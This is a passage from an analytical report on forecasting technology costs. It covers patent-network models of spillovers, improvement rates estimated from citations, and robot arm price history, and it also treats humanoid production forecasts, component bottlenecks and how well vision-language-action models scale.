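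Even the smaller exponent might not hold if production grew too fast for engineers to apply what they had learned. The wartime data are somewhat reassuring. In the labour-hours data, cumulative production grew by about 0.20 a month, although this overstates the growth because it leaves out earlier production. Labour hours still fell by about 14% per doubling of cumulative production after accounting for the time trend. But for the 523 products with full unit costs, the fall was only about 4% per doubling. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in cumulative production would cut cost by about a third through experience, compared with 89% at the typical published learning rate of 20%.

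## Whether fast progress spreads to linked technologies

American wartime factories cut their costs partly for reasons unrelated to how much each had produced. Progress in other technologies is one possible reason. A robot maker can buy a better motor, which a forecaster can account for by adding up the costs of parts. The maker can also use an idea developed for another purpose, which is harder to observe. Researchers look for this kind of spillover in patents, because each patent lists earlier patents that it builds on. If progress spreads through these links, a forecaster could use one technology's rate of progress to predict a change in another's.

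### Turning citations into a network

Patent offices sort patents into classes by subject. In *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) treated about 650 of these classes as separate technological domains. Their data cover 9.83 million US patents from 1836 to 2017 and 91 million citations.

For each year from 1947, the researchers counted how often patents in one domain cited patents in each of the others. When a patent belonged to several domains, they divided its citations among them. They then turned the counts into shares, which show where a domain gets its knowledge.

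Suppose half of the citations in robot gripper patents go to other gripper patents, 30% go to sensor patents and 20% go to motor patents. Without the citations to other gripper patents, sensors have a weight of 60% and motors 40%. If sensor patenting grows by 10% a year and motor patenting by 2%, the weighted average growth of grippers' neighbouring technologies is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2%, or 6.8% a year.

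Pichler and colleagues compared this figure with the growth of each domain's own patenting. Domains whose neighbours in the 2000 network grew quickly over the next ten years tended to grow quickly too. This is a harder test than comparing the number of patents, because a domain with many patents one year usually has many the next, while growth rates are erratic. The link also appeared in growth over one and five years, and it tended to get stronger over the decades.

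As a control, they kept each domain's citation shares but assigned them to other domains at random, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average correlation was close to zero, so a general boom in patenting can't explain the result. A shared cause still could explain it. For example, demand for mobile phones might raise patenting in both radio and batteries, and engineers in the two fields might also cite each other.

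### Two linked technologies

Pichler and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which new knowledge depends on research effort and on existing knowledge, both in the domain itself and in the domains it cites. With two technologies, the long-run growth rate of knowledge in the first is

g₁ = (α × λ₁ + β × W₁₂ × g₂) / (1 − β × W₁₁)

Here λ₁ is the yearly growth of research effort in technology 1, and g₂ is the growth rate of knowledge in technology 2. W₁₁ and W₁₂ are the shares of technology 1's citations that go to itself and to technology 2. α and β measure how strongly new knowledge responds to effort and to existing knowledge.

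In their example, α and β are both 0.5, and research effort grows by 2% a year in technology 1 and 5% in technology 2. The table compares two technologies that cite only themselves with two that each send half their citations to the other. The last two rows show the effect of doubling the growth of effort in technology 1 to 4%.

| Case | Growth of technology 1 | Growth of technology 2 |
|---|---|---|
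| No links | 2% | 5% |
| Links | 2.75% | 4.25% |
| No links, more effort in technology 1 | 4% | 5% |
| Links, more effort in technology 1 | 4.25% | 4.75% |

The link speeds up the slow technology and slows down the fast one, which now gets half its knowledge from a slower field. When extra effort goes into technology 1, that technology gains 1.5 percentage points instead of 2, and technology 2 gains half a point without any extra effort of its own. So if software speeds up machinery in this model, machinery also slows down any software that draws on it.

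The strength of the link depends on β, which Pichler and colleagues estimated at 0.85 from one-year growth rates and 0.94 from ten-year rates. In the example, one extra point of growth in technology 2 adds a third of a point to technology 1. With β at 0.94, it would add almost 0.9 points. But the estimate would also include the effects of any shared causes, so 0.94 probably overstates how much one field contributes to another.

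### Forecasting patents with the network

Pichler and colleagues then tested whether the network improves forecasts. They fitted the model to data up to 2002 and predicted the number of patents in each domain for every year from 2003 to 2017. They compared these predictions with those of standard time-series models that extend each domain's own record.

One version of the network model used the actual future growth of the domains that each domain cites. Its errors were on average 28 percentage points smaller than those of forecasts based on the domain's own record. The other version used only information available in 2002, and its errors were about 20 points smaller. For example, if the domain's own record gives a forecast that is wrong by 70% and the network model gives one that is wrong by 50%, the improvement is 20 percentage points.

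Results varied a lot around the average. Without knowledge of the neighbours' future, the network improved forecasts for 63% of domains, so for more than a third, forecasts from the domain's own record were at least as good. The improvement was statistically significant in 41% of domains, and forecasts using the network were significantly worse in 18%.

Only the 20% figure is relevant to a real forecast, since nobody knows how fast the neighbouring fields will grow over the next decade. The 28% figure is also raised somewhat by a domain's own effects on its neighbours.

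The test has other weaknesses. Every forecast starts from 2002, so a forecast that is too high in 2008 is likely to be too high in 2009, and the fifteen years are closer to one trial than to fifteen. Average percentage errors also favour methods that forecast too low. Pichler and colleagues therefore tuned their models using medians, but the 28% and 20% figures are averages.

The model's largest limitation for forecasting costs is that it predicts patents rather than costs. A field can produce more patents because its products are improving faster, because more companies have entered it, or because lawyers advise filing more often. Pichler and colleagues leave the connection between patenting and falling costs to later research, and Magee and colleagues' results suggest that the connection is weak.

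### How long a spillover lasts

Patent citations are an imperfect record of where ideas come from. Inventors may leave out earlier patents or cite them for strategic reasons, patent examiners differ in how they cite, and people cite more than they used to. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2023) avoids some of these problems by comparing the wording of patent abstracts. It covers 6.5 million US patents from 1976 to 2021, grouped into 128 sectors.

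They found larger effects with the text than with citations. An unexpected rise in innovation in neighbouring sectors raised a sector's own innovation within about five years, but the effect then faded. Stronger links to the rest of the network took more than five years to have an effect, but that effect lasted longer. Sectors responded to either kind of change only in recent decades.

If the same is true of product improvement, a forecaster shouldn't assume that a burst of progress in one field permanently speeds up another. A temporary spillover would raise performance, which would then improve at its old rate. The outcome in Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues' study is again patents, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't estimate the effect on any product.

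Distance also limits spillovers. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues cite a finding that only about a fifth of knowledge in the United States is used outside the area that produced it. An advance at software companies in one region may spread slowly to machine builders elsewhere, except through the products those builders buy.

### Estimating an improvement rate from citations

Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) used the patent citation network to estimate how fast a technology's performance improves. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, they tested several patent measures against the 30 technologies in the MIT collection, whose improvement rates were already known. The best predictor was the centrality of the patents that a technology's inventors cite. A patent is central if many chains of citations linking earlier inventions to later ones run through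 it.

Triulzi and Magee describe the calculation, which works roughly as follows:

1. Give every US patent a centrality score.
2. For each patent in the technology, average the scores of the patents it cites.
3. Compare that average with the averages in 1,000 randomly rewired versions of the citation network.
4. Rank the result against all other patents filed in the same year, on a scale from 0 to 1.
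5. Average the ranks of all the patents in the technology.

The researchers chose the predictor by repeatedly fitting each candidate to a random half of the technologies and testing it on the other half. They then fitted the best one, centrality, to all 30. Centrality has a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate, so it accounts for 64% of the variance in that logarithm.

The published estimates for the 30 technologies follow this formula to within about 4%:

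yearly improvement rate = e^(6.2x − 4.85)

where x is the average rank. For milling machines, which cut metal, x is 0.265. The exponent is then −3.21 and the rate is 4.0% a year, compared with a measured rate of 3.4%. For computer processors, x is 0.648, the exponent is −0.83 and the rate is 44%, compared with a measured 36%. An increase of 0.11 in x doubles the estimated rate.

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* applies the method to 1,757 domains. According to MIT News, the researchers identified each domain's patents from the overlap between the US and international classification systems. The estimated rates range from 1.9% to 228.8% a year, and the highest are for software.

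### What the estimates imply for robots

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* lists the largest, fastest and slowest domains, and none of them is for robots as such. It does give rates for some related fields: 8.8% a year for electric motors, 13.3% for materials testing and 21.0% for electrical measurement, which is the closest of these to sensors. The patent class that covers manipulators is common among the slowest domains, but it also includes ordinary hand tools, so this doesn't show that robot arms improve slowly.

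Several robot parts, and one tool that makes such parts, have measured rates of progress that can be compared with the patent estimates. The table uses Triulzi and Magee's figures.

| Technology | What the rate measures | Measured rate | Rate estimated from patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milling machines | Power relative to accuracy | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| Electric motors | Power per kilogram | 3.1% | 7.7% |
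| Permanent magnets | Energy per unit of volume | 4.8% | 17.9% |
| Batteries | Energy per kilogram | 7.0% | 12.1% |
| Cameras | Sensitivity | 15.6% | 34.1% |
| Processors | Transistors per chip | 36.3% | 43.6% |
| Electronic computation | Calculations per second | 33.0% | 102.0% |

All seven estimates are too high. This could be partly chance, since the method overestimated the rate for 19 of the 30 technologies and underestimated it for 11. But the errors make a large difference over ten years. A motor would deliver 1.4 times as much power per kilogram at the measured rate and 2.2 times as much at the estimated rate. Cameras would be about 5 times as sensitive at the measured rate and 30 times at the estimated one.

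Across all 30 technologies, a typical estimate is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.9, and nine are wrong by more than a factor of two. An estimate of 8.8% a year is therefore consistent with a true rate of about 4.7% to 16%. Over ten years, the lower rate would multiply performance by 1.6 and the higher one by 5.2.

These rates can't be turned into prices either, because only nine of the 30 performance measures include cost and an estimate for a new domain doesn't specify a measure. A forecaster who finds a rate for robot arms would have to decide whether it refers to lifting capacity, precision, speed or some measure per dollar.

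### Where patents help

A forecaster without patent data could sort technologies by type and use the average rate for each type. Fifteen of the 30 technologies mainly concern energy, materials, machinery, transport or crops, and their measured rates run from 1.2% to 14.9%. Predicting each one's rate as the average of the other 14 gives a typical error of 4.6 percentage points. The patent estimates have a typical error of 5.9 points, even though the researchers used these same technologies to fit the formula.

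Within this group, the correlation between centrality and the logarithm of the improvement rate is about 0.54, compared with 0.8 for all 30. Much of the method's accuracy comes from separating information technologies from the rest, which a forecaster can usually do without it.

The method does better with physical products that improve unusually fast. LEDs and industrial 3D printing, which are not among the fifteen, improved by 36% and 38% a year. Someone who grouped LEDs with light bulbs and 3D printers with machine tools would have predicted far slower progress. The patent estimates were 28% for LEDs and 52% for 3D printing, which correctly placed both among the fast technologies. With these two added to the fifteen, the patent estimates are more accurate than the group average.

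Centrality is therefore some evidence of whether a new product belongs to the slow group or the fast one, but it isn't decisive. The estimate for genome sequencing was 12% a year, but the measured rate was 29%. For permanent magnets, the estimate was almost four times the measured rate.

### Tests on technologies outside the original data

A fairer test uses a technology whose rate of improvement the researchers did not know when they fitted the formula. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) did this for hybrid corn, comparing two earlier patent-based models with yields from field trials. The trials and other yield data showed improvements of 1.2% to 2.4% a year.

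A patent-based estimate of 1.5% agreed with the yields, but only when the researchers left out patents filed from 2008 onwards, because companies had changed how they patented corn. A forecaster in 2010 might not have noticed the change. The later centrality formula estimates 4.8% a year against a measured 1.2%, even though the researchers fitted it to data that included corn.

Hybrid corn is also unusual because each patent covers one seed variety and reports its yield. Barry and colleagues could therefore check whether better varieties attracted more citations. Better varieties had attracted more citations by December 2015, but not within three years of the patent. A measure based on the citations that new patents receive would therefore be little use for a young technology. The centrality method avoids that delay by using the older patents that inventors cite.

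Another test comes from metal powder bed fusion, a kind of 3D printing in which a machine melts thin layers of metal powder to build up a part. In *Empirical estimation of metal powder bed fusion technological improvement rate*, Alves de Campos, Torres Ferreira and colleagues collected technical data on machines that companies had sold and combined the most relevant features into one measure of performance. They found that this measure improved by 26.8% a year, compared with an earlier estimate of 33.3% from patents.

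This is one of the method's better results, since both figures clearly place the technology among the fast ones. But the gap between them grows over time. If both are continuous rates, like those in the MIT collection, performance rises about 15-fold in ten years at the measured rate and 28-fold at the estimated one. The comparison also depends on which machine features the researchers chose to combine, and a manufacturer might care more about the cost of a finished part.

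### Software and other extrapolations

The highest estimates are the least reliable. The researchers fitted the formula to 30 technologies with average ranks between 0.265 and 0.782. An improvement rate of 228.8% a year requires a rank of about 0.92, and a rate of 1.9% requires about 0.14, so both ends of the published range lie outside the data.

The upper end is also hard to believe as a measure of performance. As a continuous rate, 228.8% means performance rises almost tenfold every year and more than eight-billion-fold in a decade. Some software may have improved that much on a narrow task, but the method doesn't identify the task.

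None of the 30 technologies is software. The closest is electronic computation, measured by the speed of the machines that run software. It has the highest rank of the 30, and its estimated rate is three times the measured one. If the formula overestimates rates at the top of its range, it could overestimate them more beyond that range. But the errors for the other fast technologies go in both directions, so one case isn't enough to determine how large the correction should be.

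The estimates for robots may also be out of date, because the patent data end in 2015, before most of the work on putting large AI models into robots. Robotics patents may now cite software patents more often, which could change the field's average rank and so its estimated rate of progress. If a robot domain's average rank rose from 0.40 to 0.51, the formula's estimate would rise from about 9% a year to about 19%.

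That calculation assumes that changing what inventors cite changes how fast their products improve. The data on the 30 technologies can't test this, because the researchers compared technologies with each other and did not follow any one of them as its sources of knowledge changed. Pichler and colleagues provide better evidence on change over time, but it concerns the number of patents rather than improvement rates. To claim that faster progress in AI will raise the improvement rate of robot hardware, a forecaster needs a measured case in which one technology's rate rose after it began to draw on a faster-improving one.

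## What the record of robots shows so far

Industrial robot arms can help show whether fast progress in computing speeds up progress in machines. Factories were already buying tens of thousands of them a year in the early 1990s, and every arm has a control unit, usually a computer. Arm makers could therefore use cheaper and better chips throughout the decades when chips improved fastest.

### The price of an industrial arm

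The most careful robot price series covers 1990 to 2005. *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2021) reprints it from the reports of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association. Five multinational manufacturers each gave the IFR yearly list prices and technical data for two specific models. At fixed exchange rates, the price index fell by 46.5%, or about 4% a year.

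Robots also got better, so the IFR made a second index that adjusts for quality. It split a robot into a control unit, weighted at 20%, and two groups of mechanical parts, weighted at 40% each. For the control unit it used the US producer price of computers. For the mechanical parts it tracked payload, accuracy, speed and reach, and assumed that costs rise in proportion to improvements in these measures. The adjusted index fell by 78% from 1990 to 2005, or about 10% a year, so a robot with the abilities of a 2005 model would have cost about 4.5 times as much in 1990. At the 39% yearly fall that Lafond and colleagues found for transistors, a price would drop by a factor of about 1,650 in 15 years.

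Neither index seems to correct for inflation. *Robot investments surge to record levels* (2005), an announcement from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, gives the fall in "constant 1990 US$", but this probably means 1990 exchange rates. US consumer prices rose by about half between 1990 and 2005. After adjusting for that inflation, robot prices fell about 7% a year, or 12% with the quality adjustment. That 7% is about the median for the 51 products in Lafond and colleagues' data, so robot arms got cheaper at an ordinary pace.

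Chips may have made so little difference to the price because the control unit was a small part of a robot's cost. Suppose it was 20% of the cost in 1990 and had become free by 2005. That alone would have lowered the first index from 100 to 80. The rest of the fall, to 53.5, would have come from the mechanical parts, which would have become about 2.6% cheaper a year before inflation.

The IFR stopped making these indices after 2005 because they took too much work. For later years, Jurkat and colleagues divide total sales revenue by the number of robots sold. The table shows some of their results in thousands of US dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

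| Year | Germany | North America | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 99 | 112 | – |
| 2005 | 63 | 60 | – |
| 2010 | 58 | 62 | 45 |
| 2019 | 50 | 53 | 32 |

In North America the average price of a robot fell by about 4% a year up to 2005 and by less than 1% a year after that. These averages are crude because they count every robot equally, whatever its size. Customers have been buying more small robots, which lowers the average even if no model gets cheaper.

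Data from Japan also show a slowdown. *Measuring Robot Quality* (Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues, 2021) compares the average price per robot in Japanese sales data with the Bank of Japan's quality-adjusted price index for robots. If the average price rises relative to the index, the robots sold must be getting better. The index fell fastest in the 1990s, more slowly in the 2000s, and hardly at all after 2010. Annual growth in quality per robot was about 3 percentage points lower in the 2010s than in the 2000s, and on most of the paper's measures quality fell in the 2010s.

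Fujiwara and colleagues don't know exactly how the Bank adjusts for quality, and a shift towards simpler robots would look like falling quality. But they found the slowdown with every method they tried, including some meant to remove the effect of such shifts.

The IFR estimates that the robot makes up about a third of the cost of an installed system, with the rest going on computers, software and other equipment. According to Boston Consulting Group figures quoted by The Robot Report, the total cost of owning and operating a robotic spot welder fell from $182,000 in 2005 to $133,000 in 2014, or about 3.4% a year. The group forecast a further 22% fall by 2025, or about 2% a year.

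### Output of arms

Robot arms became a better deal for factories even at this slow pace, because wages kept rising. According to the UN announcement, the price of a robot relative to workers' pay fell by 73% between 1990 and 2004, or by 89% after adjusting for better performance. Sales still grew slowly and unevenly. *2001 was a record year for robot investment in Europe* gives worldwide sales of about 53,000 in 1993 and almost 99,000 in 2000, followed by a 21% drop in one year. AI Online gives about 121,000 for 2005.

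The International Federation of Robotics reports that factories installed 542,000 robot arms in 2024 (*Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years*, 2025) and more than 600,000 in 2025 (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*). Output has grown by about 8% a year since 1993, doubling roughly every nine years. The federation expects installations to grow by about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, so the industry doesn't forecast a boom in arms.

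These sales figures allow a rough estimate of the arm's learning rate. If we interpolate the missing years and estimate earlier production with Lafond and colleagues' method, cumulative production slightly more than doubled between 1993 and 2005. The list-price index fell by 28% over those years, which implies a learning rate of about 25%. The quality-adjusted index fell by 59%, which implies a rate of just over 50%. Both rates are probably too high to apply to a robot whose output is growing quickly, because progress that would have happened anyway inflates the estimated learning rate of a slow-growing product.

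### Output of newer robots

Production of other kinds of robot is growing much faster. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, estimates output in 2025 and its doubling time since 2022 for five types. The last column of the table extends each trend to 2031.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time | Output in 2031 at that rate |
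|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 66 million |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months | 12 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 0.9 million |
| Wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) | 33 million | 42 months | 108 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 73 million |

Denain and Rivière's own extrapolations for 2031 are mostly higher. They project 75 million humanoids, which roughly fits the doubling time, but their figure of 24 million quadrupeds is twice the one in the table. Their projections of 593 million wheeled robots and 312 million drones are more than four times what the doubling times imply, so these figures don't simply continue the trend.

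They consider the humanoid trend the least reliable of the five. Going from a few hundred units to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the machines can't yet do much useful work. Quadrupeds are a better guide, since customers use them for inspection, security and surveillance.

### What a sudden rise in demand could do

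Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Their reference class consists of cases in which a shock forced manufacturers to raise output quickly. The table shows how much yearly output multiplied before and after each shock.

| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
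| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

They conclude that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Quadruped output now grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. A shock would raise that factor to between 3.2 and 5.1, so output would double every five to seven months. For drones, wheeled robots and arms, they expect doubling times of 10 to 16 months.

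The borrowing here is modest, because each type of robot keeps its own starting rate and borrows only the acceleration. The range leaves out the highest and lowest cases in the table. Output rose in every case, so the set can't show how often a surge in demand fails to raise it. Denain and Rivière note that the cases are optimistic because wartime governments could redirect whole industries, but pessimistic because demand for robots able to replace human labour could be far larger.

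In their main scenario, the shock comes at the end of 2027, when humanoid output has reached about 200,000 a year and its doubling time has lengthened to about nine months. Three years of faster growth would raise output to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

### Factories and reducers

Denain and Rivière check this result against what manufacturers would have to build. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and they think a new robot factory in China would take six to nine months with unlimited funding. In most Western countries it would take two years or more, although converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months.

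One estimate of the factory space humanoids need is based on RoboFab, the plant of the US company Agility. The plant covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year, though it currently makes 150 to 500. At 60% of its target, it would make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the figure for car factories. Making ten million humanoids a year would then take about 110 million square feet, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and 40,000 to 120,000 workers. Neither the space nor the workforce is large compared with the car industry's, so factories would delay the growth of output more than limit it.

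The supply of parts is a tighter limit. Denain and Rivière divided the world's current output of each component by the number a humanoid needs. The table shows how many humanoids a year each component's output could supply if humanoid makers bought all of it.

| Component | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
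| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but push weakly, so the reducer trades speed for force, which lets a small motor lift a heavy limb. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year. A humanoid uses six, so current reducer production limits output to about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number produced in 2025.

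The limit can rise, because reducers don't need the clean rooms or extreme precision of chip factories. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock. With a shock, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

They therefore lower the forecast they drew from past shocks. For the end of 2030, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would need unusual luck. Their central estimate for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million a year. For drones, they consider 100 to 200 million achievable and 300 to 500 million ambitious. All these figures assume the shock of late 2027 and ordinary human management, and exclude robots that build robots, which forecasts of an industrial explosion depend on.

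### Shipments in 2026

The first figures since the report roughly fit its trend. Counterpoint, a market research firm, put 2025 installations at 16,000, according to OODA Loop's *China dominates global humanoid robot market with over 80% of installations*. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026. Another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

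A doubling time of six months would mean 64,000 humanoids in 2026. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 figure, which implies a doubling time of nearly seven months. The rise from an average of 11,000 a quarter in the first half to 16,000 in the third quarter implies a doubling time of about eight months. The doubling time may therefore be lengthening towards the nine months that Denain and Rivière assumed for the end of 2027, though one quarter is weak evidence.

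Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ widely. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports an estimate of 19,100 from the firm Smart Analytics Global. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) cites the research firm IDC's figure of more than 19,000 for China alone, which implies over 24,000 worldwide. A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies shipped over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). At the recent pace, shipments would grow from the lowest of these figures to the highest in four or five months.

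Forecasts differ even more. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley expected sales of about 28,000 humanoids in China in 2026. The same month, the Chinese data company GGII expected China's output to pass 100,000 and perhaps reach 200,000, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026). If China's share stayed near IDC's 78%, sales there had already passed Morgan Stanley's figure by September. To reach GGII's lower figure, well over half the year's robots would have to come in the last three months.

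Buyers still don't use most humanoids for physical work. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, performance, research and data collection made up more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, compared with 13% for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses and logistics. Eastmoney reports that most of the third quarter's growth came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops. Demand for robots as entertainment could level off long before demand from factories begins.

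### Prices and costs of humanoids

The best price figures come from the share prospectus of Unitree, a Chinese company. China Daily gives the following averages per humanoid, in yuan (about 6.8 to the dollar).

| Period | Average selling price | Average production cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 593,000 | 73,200 |
| 2024 | 260,000 | – |
| 2025, first three quarters | 167,000 | 62,200 |

The price fell by 72%, while the production cost fell by 15%. In 2023 Unitree charged about eight times what a robot cost to make, and by 2025 less than three times. Most of the price drop therefore came from a smaller margin over production cost, which also has to cover research and other overheads. Part of the drop reflects Unitree's introduction of a smaller humanoid, the G1, in 2024.

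List prices show how much the robots vary. In 2026 Unitree's cheapest humanoid, the R1, started at 26,900 yuan, less than half the average production cost of its 2025 robots. Noetix offered a consumer model for 9,998 yuan, while an industrial model from Astribot started at 89,900. The Noetix model has little in common with Unitree's 2023 robots, so the 98% drop from Unitree's 2023 average to the Noetix price three years later is not a like-for-like comparison.

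Average revenue per robot is much higher than these list prices. Smart Analytics Global forecasts nearly 60,000 robots and $1.6 billion in revenue for 2026, or about $27,000 (180,000 yuan) per robot. AgiBot, the largest maker, reported revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). It shipped 9,700 humanoids in that time, so its revenue per robot was at most about 206,000 yuan, and less if some of the revenue came from other products.

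Makers' statements about cost are less precise. TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026) quotes ENGINEAI's chief executive, Zhao Tongyang, as saying that comparable robots cost more than 1 million yuan three years earlier. A week later, Yicai Global's *Falling Costs, Converging Hardware Push Humanoid Robot Race Toward AI* (2026) reported that Zhao put the cost at several million yuan "a few years ago". A prototype built by hand can easily cost that much, so the claim may be true but weak evidence of what robots already in production cost.

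Denain and Rivière report that Chinese makers sell quadruped robots for over 90% less than the US company Boston Dynamics does, with the cheapest models at about $1,600. This is a difference between companies, so it doesn't show how fast the price of any one quadruped has fallen.

### What learning rate the figures imply

Unitree's figures can give a rough learning rate for humanoids. If worldwide humanoid output doubled every six months, cumulative production doubled about 3.75 times between mid-2023 and the midpoint of the 2025 period. The fall in price then implies a learning rate of 29%, which is higher than that of solar modules. The fall in production cost implies a rate of 4%, which is lower than that of wind turbines.

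Neither estimate is precise. Farmer and Lafond's relationship between improvement rate and volatility suggests a volatility of about 0.53 for the price and 0.09 for the cost. With only about two years of changes, the one-standard-deviation range is 14% to 41% for the price and 1% to 7% for the cost. The estimates also depend on how experience is measured. If Unitree's own cumulative production is the right measure, and it grew a hundredfold, they fall to 17% for the price and 2% for the cost.

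The price trend can't continue for long unless costs start falling faster. At these two rates, the price would drop below the production cost after about 3.4 more doublings of cumulative production, which could take only two years. If humanoids are in a shakeout like the one solar modules went through, the 29% rate is temporary.

Prices fell more slowly at another maker, Leju. Its average price dropped by nearly 26% in 2025, to 308,100 yuan, according to China Daily. If cumulative production quadrupled over the year, that is a drop of about 14% per doubling. With a record this short, a forecaster should also give considerable weight to rates from other products.

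### Fast parts and slow parts

Some robot parts come from industries that improve quickly and would keep doing so without robots. Processors are the clearest example, but cameras and batteries also improved faster than electric motors in Triulzi and Magee's data. These are gains in performance, so they partly make robots better rather than cheaper.

Robot makers can do little to make these parts get cheaper faster. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world produces 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Whether cameras get cheaper will depend on demand from phone and car makers.

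Reducers are different because most of them would go into robots. Five million humanoids a year would need 30 million planetary reducers, ten times the current output. If that output has been growing by 10% a year, one such year would match everything that manufacturers have made so far. Reducers are improving slowly now, but if production does drive down costs, a robot boom would affect their cost more than that of any other part. The same holds to a lesser degree for roller screws, torque sensors and encoders.

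There are early signs that robot parts are becoming standardized. A component supplier told Yicai Global that customers used to order custom parts for a few dozen robots and change the design every three to six months, while in 2026 a first order could cover 1,000 robots. An analyst quoted by China Daily said that suppliers to electric-car makers could provide more than half of a humanoid's core components, including motors and reducers. That would cut costs early, but suppliers that already make millions of motors for cars will gain little extra experience from robots.

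The arm's record suggests how much fast-improving parts could reduce a humanoid's cost. If the computer made up 20% of a humanoid's production cost, as it did for the arm, a free computer would save Unitree about 12,000 of the 62,200 yuan. The real share could be larger, since a humanoid has a more powerful computer than a factory arm, as well as cameras and a battery.

Hands could push the mechanical share up instead. Denain and Rivière's parts list is for a fairly simple humanoid without very dexterous hands. Tesla's current design has roughly 50 actuators in each hand (the motorised units that move the fingers), and Denain and Rivière estimate that the number of reducers per robot could triple or more if the industry followed it. Fingers also need much smaller reducers than legs do, so existing factories may not be able to supply them. A robot that can do delicate work with a simple gripper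 avoids most of this cost, and Denain and Rivière note that the company Physical Intelligence has already used software to do some high-precision tasks that way.

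## Whether progress in AI carries over to what robots can do

Decades of fast progress in chips did little to lower the price of a robot arm, but better software could still change what the same arm can do. AI could do this in several ways. Developers can train robots with the methods that produced language models, using recordings of movement in place of text. A general AI model, like those behind chatbots, can operate a robot directly, as a person does by remote control. AI can also do the research that leads to better robots. These routes need different inputs and have different limits, so progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the others.

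### Models trained to move robots

Developers who apply the methods of language models to robots mostly train vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the plate on the stove" and produces movements for the arm. It usually has two parts. A vision-language model, already trained on huge amounts of text and images, converts the camera images and the instruction into a long list of numbers. An action head then converts those numbers and the robot's current position into a short sequence of movements.

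The action head learns from demonstrations, which are recordings of the task done correctly. In one common method, developers mix a demonstration with random noise and train the action head to recover the real movement. When the robot is operating, the action head starts from pure noise and turns it into a usable movement in a few steps.

In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a better vision-language model helps. They used vision-language models with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and kept the action head's design, the demonstrations and the training budget the same. They froze the vision-language model, so only the action head learned from robot data. The table shows success rates.

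| Test | Models of 2 to 32 billion parameters | Model of 552 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tabletop tasks | 91–94% | 96% |
| The same tasks with changed objects or scenes | at most 31% | 45% |
| Unfamiliar kitchens, 30 demonstrations per task | 22–26% | 31% |
| Unfamiliar kitchens, 100 demonstrations per task | 43–46% | 55% |
| Plugging in a charger with real arms | 4 of 10 (2 billion only) | 9 of 10 |

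On one set of simulated tasks, the largest model did better with 10 demonstrations per task (87.8%) than a 2-billion-parameter model did with 50 (85.6%). Using the larger model therefore helped more than giving the smaller one five times as much robot data, even though the larger one was a general model not made for robots. This is fairly direct evidence that progress in general AI can improve robots.

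Larger models did not always score higher. On the changed scenes, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 23%, while a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 29%. The largest model also differs from the others in design, so size may not explain all of its lead. The charger result comes from only ten attempts per model, and chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

### How ability grows with data

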